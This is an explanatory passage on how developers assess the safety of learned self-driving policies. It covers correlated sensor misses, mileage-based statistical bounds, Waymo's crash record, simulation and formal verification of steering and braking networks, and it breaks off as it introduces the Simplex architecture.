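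The main example is a vehicle stopped partly in the car's lane, which camera, radar and lidar channels must each detect. The engineers vary features of the scene, such as the vehicle's angle and how far it sticks out (its offset), and measure how each channel's detection distance changes. In a simulated exercise, 100 runs that changed one feature at a time failed to show that the angle mattered, but 96 runs that covered all the combinations showed that it did and that its effect depended on speed. The engineers then draw a network of causes in which the same angle, offset and speed influence all three channels, and simulate the whole scenario many times.

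Once a common cause is in the model, the analysts no longer have to assume that it affects each sensor separately. They only have to assume that the remaining errors are independent in a scene with a given angle, offset and speed, which is much easier to believe. As in hazard analysis, however, the team can include only the causes it has thought of.

The published numbers are illustrative. Neither BMW's framework nor Mobileye's papers report a measured correlation between the misses of real cameras, radars and lidars, which is needed to settle the dispute. Simulations can partly substitute for that measurement. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several driving architectures when a functional insufficiency affected one channel and when it affected two. Collisions increased in the two-channel designs once both channels had a faulty picture of the world. Adding a third channel, even a limited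 one, let the car keep driving in more of the tests. The experimenters chose which channels would fail, so the simulations show the consequences of a shared failure but not how often one happens.

Safety engineers already recognise that a design is weaker when its components struggle in the same situations. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists possible "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a safety argument, for designs where one component guards another. One is insufficient diversity, either because both components rely on a common system such as GPS or because their sensors find similar situations difficult.

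### How an unfamiliar scene becomes a common cause

Engineers analysing dependent failures usually look for something inside the car that both channels share. When the channels use learned components, a situation on the road can cause both to fail.

Suppose the example car now has a camera network and a lidar network. In familiar scenes, each misses one blocked lane in 10,000, and their misses are independent. Neither has learned to brake for an overturned lorry, so both miss every one. If an overturned lorry accounts for one blocked lane in a million, the pair fails about 1.01 times per million blocked lanes, roughly a hundred times its rate in familiar scenes, and almost all of those failures involve overturned lorries. But a test with 100,000 blocked lanes has about a 90% chance of containing no overturned lorry, in which case its results would look just like those of two independent channels.

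Like any statistical bound, a measured correlation therefore holds only for the mix of situations in the test. If the car moves to a city where lorries overturn ten times as often, the pair fails almost ten times as often, even though neither network has changed.

Two networks might lack the same experience for several reasons. Cameras and lidars are often mounted on the same data-collection cars, so the networks' training sets come from the same drives. The people who label the recordings may also follow a single list of object types, which leaves both networks without labels for anything missing from the list. Developers can avoid these causes by using separate fleets and labelling teams. But overturned lorries are rare everywhere, so even separate fleets will probably both record too few of them.

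Using different methods may help more than using different data. A lidar measures the distance to the lorry's roof whether or not any network recognises a lorry, so a simple program that brakes for any large solid surface in the lane could stop the car without any training examples. Mobileye does something similar within its camera channel, where one algorithm detects vehicles by their appearance and another by triangulation between several cameras. A lidar network that has learned to report only familiar shapes loses this advantage, because it may treat the lorry's roof as background even though the sensor measured it accurately.

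The simple lidar program may also brake unnecessarily for steam or a drifting plastic sheet. Engineers can reduce these false alarms by filtering out returns that look unimportant, but each filter may also discard a real obstacle. If the lidar program ignores large flat surfaces that resemble nothing on its list, and the camera network ignores them too, both channels will again miss the lorry.

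## What can driving data prove about conditions it does not contain?

Developers can test a policy without knowing how it works by letting it drive and counting its failures. The count includes failures whatever their cause, including those that no analyst predicted and mistakes that two redundant channels share. It supports a statistical bound, but the bound holds only for driving like that in the test, so its value for a learned policy depends on how much conditions can change afterwards.

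### How many kilometres without a death?

Suppose a car has the same small probability *p* of a fatal accident in every kilometre, and that each kilometre is an independent trial. The probability that it drives *N* kilometres without a fatal accident is (1 − p)^N. A clean record is good evidence only if a car with an unacceptable accident rate would be unlikely to achieve it. Developers therefore take *p* as the highest rate they would accept, choose a small probability α (the significance level), and drive far enough that:

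(1 − p)^N ≤ α

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when *p* is tiny, gives:

N ≥ −ln(α) / p

At a significance level of 5%, −ln(α) is about 3, so the car has to drive three times the average distance between accidents at the threshold rate. Gottschalk and colleagues derive a rough human rate of one fatal accident per 250 million km from German figures for 2019. To show that a car does better, developers need about 750 million km without a fatal accident, or 1.15 billion km at a significance level of 1%. If one fatal accident happens, the distance at 5% rises to about 1.2 billion km. The true distances are longer, because the German estimate counts every death as a separate accident.

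The formula is standard in reliability testing. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applied it to driverless cars and concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of their safety, at least for deaths and injuries. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate takes 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph.

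Demonstrating safety takes more miles if the car's record includes any deaths. If its true fatality rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, developers need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is lower. If the rate is 5% lower, they need 215 billion. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the car matches the human rate of reported injuries.

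### Rare conditions and missing ones

A test with no fatal accidents limits the harm from conditions that never came up in it. Suppose overturned lorries appear once in 10 billion km, and the example car always has a fatal accident when it meets one. A test of 750 million km has a 93% chance of including none, but this weakness adds only one fatal accident per 10 billion km, a fortieth of the human rate. If lorries overturned often enough to matter, the test would probably have included some. The test therefore limits the combined harm of all the car's weaknesses, including undiscovered ones, provided future driving has the same mix of conditions.

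Now suppose the car moves to a city where overturned lorries are a thousand times as common. It will have one fatal accident per 10 million km from this cause alone, which is 25 times the human rate, and the test results would not have shown this risk.

Some conditions may have had no chance of appearing in the test, such as snow when all the driving was in a desert city. Let *e* be the share of future kilometres driven in such conditions. The data support a limit of *p* on the remaining kilometres but no limit on these, where the probability of an accident could be anything up to 1. So the strongest statement that follows from the data is:

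total risk per kilometre ≤ (1 − e) × p + e

If *e* is one in 100,000 and *p* is one in 250 million, the first term is about 0.000000004 and the second is 0.00001. The limit on the total is therefore about one fatal accident per 100,000 km, 2,500 times the human rate. More driving in the old conditions reduces only the first term, which is already negligible.

No one expects a car to have a fatal accident in every unfamiliar kilometre, but assuming a lower rate requires other evidence. For the unfamiliar kilometres to add no more risk than *p*, the car may have a fatal accident in at most one in 2,500 of them. Developers could demonstrate that by driving only 7,500 unfamiliar kilometres without a fatal accident. They can do this for snow, because they know where to find it, but not for a condition that nobody has identified.

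### Assumptions that would narrow the gap

Developers can bound the added risk by assuming that conditions will change only slightly. If the new mix of situations differs from the old one in at most a share *d* of driving, the accident rate rises by at most *d*. To keep the added risk down to the human rate, *d* has to be about four in a billion, and detecting a change that small would take roughly as much driving as the original test.

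A limit on ratios is more useful. If no situation becomes more than *w* times as common as it was in the test, the accident rate is at most *w × p*, because each situation contributes at most *w* times what it did before. If *w* is 10, developers can compensate by driving ten times as far, 7.5 billion km. For the city with a thousand times as many overturned lorries, *w* would have to be 1,000. If a situation had no chance of appearing in the test and now appears occasionally, the ratio is infinite and this method gives no bound.

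When analysts know the actual ratios, they can reweight old data to match new conditions. For example, the robotaxi company Waymo divides its cities into small map cells and weights each cell's human crash rate by the miles its own cars drive there. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't correct for time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Location is about the easiest condition to measure. To calculate a ratio for "objects in the lane that look unlike anything in the training data", someone would have to recognise and count such objects in both places.

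Assessors can also use what they knew before the test. In Bayesian inference they express that knowledge as a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. Assessors could get almost any answer by choosing a convenient prior, so Salako and Muhammad use *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

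Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before the test, that the car has no more than one fatal accident per 2.5 billion km, ten times better than the human figure. The least favourable prior puts that 90% at exactly one per 2.5 billion, and the other 10% just above one per 250 million. The odds that the car beats human drivers start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. A clean record therefore has to be 19/9, or about 2.1, times as likely for the good car as for the bad one:

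N × (1/250 million − 1/2.5 billion) = ln(19/9)

This gives about 208 million km instead of 750 million.

The test is shorter only because of the assessor's initial 90%. Salako and Muhammad suggest deriving such figures from structured interviews with experts, who consider test results, the quality of the development process and experience with similar systems. Other people can review that evidence, but they can check the 90% itself only by running the long road test that the prior was meant to shorten. The interviews also can't account for a condition that is missing from the test and that no expert has considered.

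The assumption that trials are independent also matters. Salako and Muhammad calculated that if an assessor has some doubt about it, a growing run of successes first raises confidence but eventually lowers it towards zero. Confidence falls because a car that happened to stay in easy conditions would also produce a very long clean run.

### When the log leaves out the type of failure

In a study published in August 2026, Salako and Muhammad mainly examine how much these calculations depend on the detail in the records. They consider a runtime monitor, which can fail by allowing a dangerous action or by blocking a safe one. A coarse log records that the monitor was wrong, but not which of these errors it made.

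In their example, the assessor is 90% confident at the outset that the monitor errs no more than about once in nine billion decisions. The monitor makes about 900 billion decisions without an error and then makes one. The number of further correct decisions needed to restore 95% confidence depends on what the assessor knows:

| Assessor's information | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|
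| Type of error unknown | About 10 billion |
| Type known, and each type has a minimum rate in practice | About 10 trillion |
| Type known, but only the total error rate has a minimum | No number is enough |

The assessor in the last row accepts that even a good monitor makes some errors, but has no evidence against the possibility that all of those errors are false alarms. If they are, a single missed hazard proves that the monitor is not a good one, however many successes follow.

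The assessor with the least information thus reaches the most optimistic conclusion, even though the method is designed to be pessimistic, because it is conservative only relative to the evidence used. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of error types that could produce the total, and reporting the lowest confidence. The gap arises only when the log contains failures.

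The failure rates are illustrative, and no real monitor has a log of 900 billion checked decisions. Checking a decision is also difficult. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, an analyst has to work out what would have happened without braking to decide whether it was necessary. The warning is still relevant to fleets, whose crash records also leave out important details.

### Software updates

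Each of these calculations assumes the car stays the same throughout. Salako and Muhammad say their results apply only between significant software updates or changes of environment. Kilometres driven before an update are evidence about the old policy, which no longer drives the car.

Some statistical methods let an assessor count evidence from an old version of the software toward a new one, if the assessor can argue that the new version is an improvement. With conventional code, engineers can compare the two versions and see which functions changed. But retraining adjusts weights throughout a network, so the new version may do better in every test scenario and still stop responding to something rare that the old version handled.

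Even the largest fleets drive too few miles to restart the count with each new version. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 271.3 million by June 2026. At that pace, one unchanged version would need more than two years to cover 750 million km.

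Waymo combines the results of all its releases. It argues that splitting them would weaken the statistics, and that researchers routinely pool different makers' versions of technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's past effect on road safety, but it gives no separate limit for a newly installed version.

### Waymo's record

Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote their report. Waymo's safety page covers 271.3 million miles (about 437 million km) driven in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

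The company counts the crashes it must report to the US road safety regulator, regardless of fault. It compares these with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways and weighting by location. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
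|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo publishes the reductions as percentages and as numbers of crashes avoided, which together give the crash counts. It shows its intervals only in graphs, so the intervals in the table come from a standard Poisson calculation on those counts, which treats the human crash rate as exact.

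The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where 404 were expected, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, where 169 were expected. Waymo's researchers used the same approach in peer-reviewed papers covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25 million miles and found 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than with human-driven cars. Compared with newer human-driven cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

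The intervals account only for chance, and errors in the benchmark could matter more. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that dividing crashes by miles does not make a comparison valid, because geography, operating conditions and how the benchmark is constructed also affect it. Waymo was too confident when it announced in September 2026 that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. That number is an estimated difference in crashes, and it could range from roughly 810 to 870 by chance alone.

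### Independent checks

The best independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read the description of each incident reported from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it, rather than using Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas (95% interval 60% to 75%).

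The results by city were less uniform. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where it had only two of these crashes. Across the cities, its rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but this was based on three crashes and the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69. The data were therefore compatible with far fewer cyclist crashes than human drivers have, or with more than three times as many. Waymo's newer figures are much better evidence, with nine injury crashes involving cyclists against 65 expected.

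Teoh and colleagues point out that 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect across all the companies that report driverless crashes. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, against 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the share rose to 44%, which closed about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence of a large benefit, though empty seats probably still explain part of the drop in injury crashes.

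The crash descriptions that Teoh and colleagues relied on also have a weakness, because the operating companies write them. Jang used a language model to determine from the descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. Human readers may do better, but the finding that Waymo's cars rear-end others 91% less often depends on two crashes identified by reading such descriptions.

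The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so Waymo could beat it without driving as safely as a sober, attentive person. Nobody can make the same comparison for most of Waymo's competitors because, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they don't publish their mileage.

Despite these problems, the evidence is strong that Waymo's service has had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on comparable streets. Police reports, insurance claims and airbag data all indicate a large reduction.

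### What a good average leaves open

If a Waymo car always seriously injured someone in a condition that arises once in 100 million miles, that condition would have caused about three serious crashes over 271 million miles, which is how many Waymo had. The record is therefore compatible with a car that fails every time in some rare condition, but it does limit the combined rate of serious crashes from all such conditions. At the upper end of the confidence interval, Waymo cars would have one serious crash per 31 million miles from all causes, compared with one per 4.7 million for human drivers.

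The evidence on deaths is weaker. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo says its mileage is still too low for a statistically significant result, and it does not report deaths separately.

All of this applies to the past mix of conditions, which Waymo is changing. Its safety data cover surface streets in cities without appreciable snow. In July 2026 it announced that it was preparing for driverless operation in Denver, which has snowy winters, and had begun testing its system on a new type of car. It has also been preparing to take passengers on freeways in Dallas. In the published comparison, kilometres driven under these new conditions belong to the share *e* in the formula. Waymo may well have other evidence about them, and it uses a separate safety review to decide whether a release is ready.

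The crash record also reflects the whole service, not just the learned policy. In uncommon situations, a Waymo car can ask a remote human assistant for information. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the crash rate doesn't show what the software would have done without help in the situations least familiar to it.

### What simulation adds

Developers can create rare situations in a simulator. In *importance sampling*, they run dangerous scenarios far more often than these occur on the road, then reduce the weight of each result to match how often its scenario really occurs. Suppose overturned lorries appear once in 10 million km. Developers simulate 10,000 of them, and the car has a fatal accident in 200, or 2%. Overturned lorries therefore add an estimated one fatal accident per 500 million km to the real accident rate. A real car would have to drive 100 billion km to meet that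 many overturned lorries.

If lorries overturn twice as often as assumed, the estimate should be twice as high. If the network recognises simulated lorries more easily than real ones, the 2% is wrong, and running another million simulations will make it more precise but won't correct it. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need validated simulation models or other detailed inputs. They also cite Zhao and co-authors, who call for firmer statistical rules on when to stop testing and how to estimate the remaining risk.

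Some simulators generate continuous traffic, so testers don't have to script each scenario. *TeraSim* (2025) used one to test the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. In about 6,000 runs, the planner crashed roughly four times per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. A rate that high is easy to measure, and developers could use the crashes to find problems. But the simulator gave the planner the true position of every object around it, so the test could not include crashes caused by failing to see something. The example car has no separate planner, so a simulator could test it only with artificial camera images.

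Using recordings of real accidents avoids some of the guesswork about which scenarios to include. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But these are all crashes that people failed to avoid, and many involved speeding, drink or inattention. A collection of fatal human crashes is therefore unlikely to include hazards that most people would see and stop for, such as an overturned lorry on a clear day.

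## Can a mathematical proof cover conditions nobody drove?

Developers have the network's weights as well as driving records. A trained network is a long calculation made of multiplications, additions and a few simple functions. In *formal verification*, engineers use the weights to prove that the output stays within a limit for every input in a stated set, including inputs no camera has recorded. A successful proof gives a worst-case bound, so engineers don't need to estimate how often each input occurs on the road.

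### Passing a whole set through a network

The usual method is *bound propagation*. Engineers start with a set of images instead of a single one, and work out layer by layer what range of values each neuron can take. Multiplying and adding ranges is easy, but the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, makes the problem harder. Its graph is a line that bends at zero. When thousands of neurons could each have an input of either sign, there are too many combinations of signs to check one by one. For each of these neurons, bound propagation therefore encloses the bent line between two straight ones, which ordinary algebra can carry into the next layer.

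As an example, take a toy network whose only input is the strength of fog, *s*, from 0 (clear) to 1 (thick). Its output is a steering error in degrees, and it has two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(s)
h₂ = ReLU(2s − 1)
steering error = h₁ − h₂

1. Find the range entering each neuron. The first receives values from 0 to 1, and the second receives values from −1 to 1.
2. The first neuron never receives a negative number, so h₁ = s exactly.
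3. The second might receive either sign. For any *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least 0 and at most (z + 1)/2. Putting in z = 2s − 1 gives 0 ≤ h₂ ≤ s.
4. Combine the two. The error is s − h₂, so it is at least s − s = 0 and at most s − 0 = s, which never exceeds 1.

The steering error must therefore be between 0 and 1 degree. Its true range is only 0 to 0.5 degrees, because the error rises to 0.5 when the fog is at half strength and then falls back to zero. A tester who tried only clear weather and full fog would find no error.

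If the tolerance were 0.8 degrees, this network would be safe but the proof would fail to show it. Splitting the range at *s* = 0.5 fixes that. Below 0.5, the second neuron outputs zero and the error is *s*; above 0.5, it outputs 2*s* − 1 and the error is 1 − *s*. The error never exceeds 0.5 in either half, so the two smaller proofs together give the exact answer. Real verifiers also split ranges, which uses more computing time but tightens the interval.

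The interval always contains the true range but can be wider. A network that passes therefore satisfies the limit, while one that fails may be unsafe or may just have too wide an interval.

### A dial for the weather

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) applied bound propagation to end-to-end steering in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They used two roads, a highway loop and an urban arterial road with tighter bends. For each road, they trained one network only on images of clear weather and another on images of clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The networks steered from a single front camera, while a separate controller held the speed at 20 mph (8.94 m/s). Because larger networks take more computation to verify, they trained a larger network, then trained small ones with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons to copy it.

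The researchers then had to write down a set of images. Verifiers usually let every pixel vary by a small amount, but a set wide enough to include a night-time image would also include countless images that no camera could produce. Ghalan and colleagues instead rendered a clear and a degraded image from the same camera position, and blended them:

image(s) = clear + s × (degraded − clear), with *s* from 0 to 1

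This leaves the verifier with one unknown number in place of thousands of pixels.

They had tried other ways of describing bad weather. Fog made with a standard formula looked reasonably similar to CARLA's fog, but the network reacted far more strongly to it. Matched pairs of real photographs came from separate drives, so the viewpoint changed along with the weather. They had to leave out rain because CARLA draws it with a random element that two fixed images cannot represent.

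### From lane width to steering tolerance

The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, so a centred car has (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 m to spare on each side. A constant steering error Δ turns the car slowly away from the lane direction. After *T* seconds, it has moved sideways by approximately:

y = v²T²Δ / 2L

where *v* is the speed and *L* the wheelbase, 3.005 m. Setting *y* to 0.668 m and *T* to 1.85 seconds gives a tolerance of about 0.84 degrees.

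*T* is the time a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. The researchers fitted *T* on the highway, using the steering error at which laps began to fail, and kept the same value for the arterial road.

At many positions along a lap, the verifier bounds how far the degraded image can move the network's steering from its output on the clear image. The researchers average these deviations, so a brief deviation to the left cancels one to the right. They first tested the single worst image, but that rejected networks that drove well. They divide the range of *s* into 16 pieces at each position. With only four, the result in one case was 1.07 times the tolerance.

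A network passes if no choice of strengths, one for each position, pushes the average beyond 0.84 degrees. The worst average is the average of the worst values at each position, so with ten strengths at each of the arterial road's 133 positions, running the network on 1,330 images would find the worst combination. This avoids driving all 10¹³³ combinations, which the paper points out would be far too many. The proof's advantage is that it also covers every strength between those ten.

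### Driven results against certified ones

Each network drove three laps in each condition. The table shows the furthest the car strayed from the lane centre, against the limit of 0.67 m.

| Road | Training images | Condition | Driving result | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear | Fog | 0.40 m | Yes |
| Highway | Clear | Night | Left its lane | No |
| Highway | Clear | Low sun | Left its lane | No |
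| Highway | Mixed | Fog | 0.11 m | Yes |
| Highway | Mixed | Night | 0.26 m | Yes |
| Highway | Mixed | Low sun | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Arterial | Clear | Fog | Left its lane | No |
| Arterial | Clear | Night | Left its lane | No |
| Arterial | Clear | Low sun | Left its lane | No |
| Arterial | Mixed | Fog | 0.59 m | No |
| Arterial | Mixed | Night | 0.30 m | No |
| Arterial | Mixed | Low sun | 0.67 m | Yes |

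All four networks also stayed in lane in clear weather, but certification is uninformative in that case because the deviation from the clear image is zero by definition.

The driving results and certification results agree in ten of the twelve cases, and no certified network left its lane. The highway results are weaker evidence than they appear because the researchers used that road to choose both the averaging rule and the value of *T*. The arterial road is the fairer test, and the results agree there in four of six cases.

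### Failures at half strength

The paper's main finding concerns the clear-trained network on the arterial road. These are its average steering errors as a multiple of the tolerance:

| Condition | At full strength | At the worst single strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01 (at *s* = 0.41) |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87 (at *s* = 0.60) |

Like the toy network, this network has its largest error somewhere in the middle, so an engineer who calculated the error only at full fog and full low sun would have passed it both times.

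Ghalan and colleagues use this to explain why the car left its lane in both conditions. But those laps were driven at full strength, where the calculated error was within tolerance, so something else must have gone wrong. One possible cause is the averaging, since a car that steers too far right on one stretch and too far left on the next can have an average error of zero and still cross both lane markings. Another is drift, because once the car is off course, its camera records images from positions that nobody verified. The verifier correctly rejected these two cases, but the error it calculated may not be why the car left its lane. Nobody has yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths, which the researchers leave to future work.

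In the larger table's two disagreements, the mixed-trained network drove the arterial road cleanly, in fog and at night, but the verifier refused both cases. No single strength of fog or darkness takes the network's error beyond the tolerance, but the verifier allows the strength to differ at each position, about every 14 metres. Some of these varying patterns produce errors of 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. The network therefore does fail the criterion, and any correct verifier would have to refuse both cases. Real fog can be patchy, but to cause such errors its patches would have to line up so that each one pushed the steering the same way. The refusals are therefore correct for the stated set of conditions but probably too strict for a real road.

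### From steering angles to a real road

The proven result is a limit on the network's average steering deviation over blends of particular pairs of images. Concluding from this that the car stays in its lane in fog takes several more steps, none of them proved.

The first gap is between blended images and real weather. Fog dims distant objects much more than near ones, and a blend of clear and foggy images doesn't reproduce this. Suppose full fog lets through 1% of the light from a distant car. In the standard model, fog of half the density lets through 10%, but an equal blend of the clear and foggy images keeps about 50%. For a nearby lane marking that keeps 81% of its light in full fog, the half-density fog and the blend agree almost exactly, at about 90%. No single blend matches the half-density fog for both objects. A network could therefore pass on every blend and still fail in light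 fog, or fail on a blend that real fog never produces.

The link to lane-keeping also depends heavily on *T*. The tolerance varies with 1/T², so reducing *T* from 1.85 to 1.5 seconds, roughly a surprised driver's reaction time, makes it 52% larger. The fog error at intermediate strength would then fall from 1.01 to 0.66 times the tolerance, and the patterns behind both disputed refusals would also fit within it. Ghalan and colleagues report that their highway verdicts stay the same with the shorter *T*. Some of their arterial verdicts might change.

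The tolerance also assumes that the car would otherwise be in the middle of its lane. On the arterial road, the mixed-trained network strayed up to 0.40 m from the centre in clear weather, which left much less than 0.668 m for the effects of fog or darkness. This may be why the car used almost the whole allowance when driven in the certified low-sun case, but less than half of it in the refused night case.

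The road was also empty and the networks could not brake, so the study offers no direct evidence on the example car's safety goal.

### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Verifiers have improved quickly. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by proof or counterexample. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 3,108.

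The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The number of inputs that can vary matters at least as much:

| Network in the competition | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Generator of images of a vehicle ahead | Up to 68 million | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 to about 150,000 |

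A steering network with 100,000 neurons could be verified in minutes because its images varied in only one parameter. The vision transformers were hard to verify even though they were small. Their designers had cut them to two or three layers to make verification feasible, which left them classifying only about 60% of images correctly.

Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but it lowers the network's accuracy. Among the competition's specially trained classifiers of small photographs, the two that had to tolerate the largest pixel changes classified 57–58% of images correctly, and verifiers could certify only about 35%. Across all six classifiers in that group, 5% of 60,000 verification attempts hit the 1,000-second time limit, and for one network 14% did.

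Physical changes are even harder to cover with a proof. One benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognises indoor objects when the camera moves. In a typical case, the camera moves a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a microsecond.

A proof's reliability also depends on the software that produced it. Eight of the competition's 13 tools, including the winner, gave an incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. The winner did so only once. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

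Modern driving systems are also moving away from the networks that verifiers handle best. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that combine several cameras with lidar, maps and route instructions, and output whole trajectories instead of a steering angle. Some also predict future scenes or use language models.

### Following the car from step to step

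Each steering command changes what the camera records next, which the steering study does not account for but *closed-loop reachability* does. Engineers start with a set of positions and speeds, bound the commands the network could give in any of them, and calculate a set containing every position and speed the car could have one step later. They repeat this until the end of a stated period. If none of these sets contains a collision, the car cannot collide within that period from any starting point in the original set. But each step adds some positions and speeds that the car could not actually reach, and the next step starts from that larger set.

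The easiest controllers to verify receive a few exact numbers and no images. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four tools on 12 such problems, with networks of no more than a thousand neurons. In the cruise-control problem, the car ahead starts 79 to 100 metres away and suddenly slows. All four tools proved that the following car keeps a safe distance for five seconds, given a starting speed known to within 0.2 m/s. The range of problems the tools could solve had barely changed since 2025.

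With a camera, engineers also need a formula for the image at each position. They train a second network to generate one. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, give the best results so far on emergency braking, which is close to the example car's task. A car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 metres away, at up to 30 m/s. One network estimates the distance from a tiny image, 32 pixels square, and another decides how hard to brake. The researchers divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to settle each one:

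| Generated images | Method | Proved safe | Crash found | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the crashes were unavoidable. The simulated car can slow by at most 7.9 m/s², so in nearly a third of the grid it would hit the obstacle even if it braked fully from the start. Almost all the unresolved colour cells are ones the researchers had not yet analysed.

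The colour images come from a generator that varies only physical quantities such as lighting, each within a stated range. The proof is much easier to interpret than one about arbitrary pixel changes, because an engineer can see which conditions it covers.

Akinwande and colleagues also found that the more accurate network was harder to verify. They tried distance estimators that use *attention*, the mechanism in transformers that relates different parts of an image to each other. In about ten GPU-hours, they verified 120 cells with a simpler convolutional network and only ten with the full-sized attention network. Yet the attention network's average error was 17 cm, against 38 cm for the simpler one. A developer might have to accept less accurate distance estimates to get a proof.

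These proofs apply to the generated images. No theorem connects those images to a camera's, so engineers have to measure the difference. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such a measurement for a similar braking task. Its generator was trained so that the network would give the same braking commands for generated images as for the simulator's own camera images. Over two seconds of driving, the car's distance and speed still differed between the two by an average of 4.45% of their range. That average covers 20 starting points and doesn't guarantee a similar difference for any other. Applying a worst-case bound on the generated images to the car therefore depends on a statistical estimate, and even that estimate concerns a simulated camera.

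### Beyond the training data, but not beyond the list

The best argument for bound propagation is that it applies directly to conditions unlike the training data, because a proof about a network doesn't depend on what the network learned from. The clear-trained highway network had never trained on fog, yet bound propagation limited its steering error over the whole range of blends, and the car then stayed within 0.40 m of the lane centre in full fog. No amount of driving in clear weather could have supported a statistical bound for fog.

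Engineers could try the same with the overturned lorry. Blending an empty street with a blocked one would only produce a transparent lorry, so they would need an image generator with separate settings for the lorry's distance, angle, colour and lighting. They could then try to prove that the example car's network brakes at every combination of settings. If the proof succeeded, it would hold for that generator's lorries even if the training data contained none. If the verifier found a combination at which the network didn't brake, the developers would have a specific image on which to correct it. But the proof would not cover a fallen tree, because somebody has to think of an obstacle before anyone can build a generator for it.

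Engineers also cannot avoid this problem by making the proof cover every possible image. Even with unlimited computing power, they would need a complete specification of which images show an obstacle, and nobody has one.

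## Can another component keep the policy's actions within safe limits?

A proof about a network has to account for everything the network might compute. Engineers can avoid that work by having the network propose each action and letting a simpler component reject it. This enforces a bound that holds no matter how unfamiliar the scene is to the network, as long as the simpler component works correctly.

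The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered this arrangement, called *Simplex*, for control systems. Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic Redundancy*, mention stability control in aircraft as one use. In a car, each cycle would run as follows:

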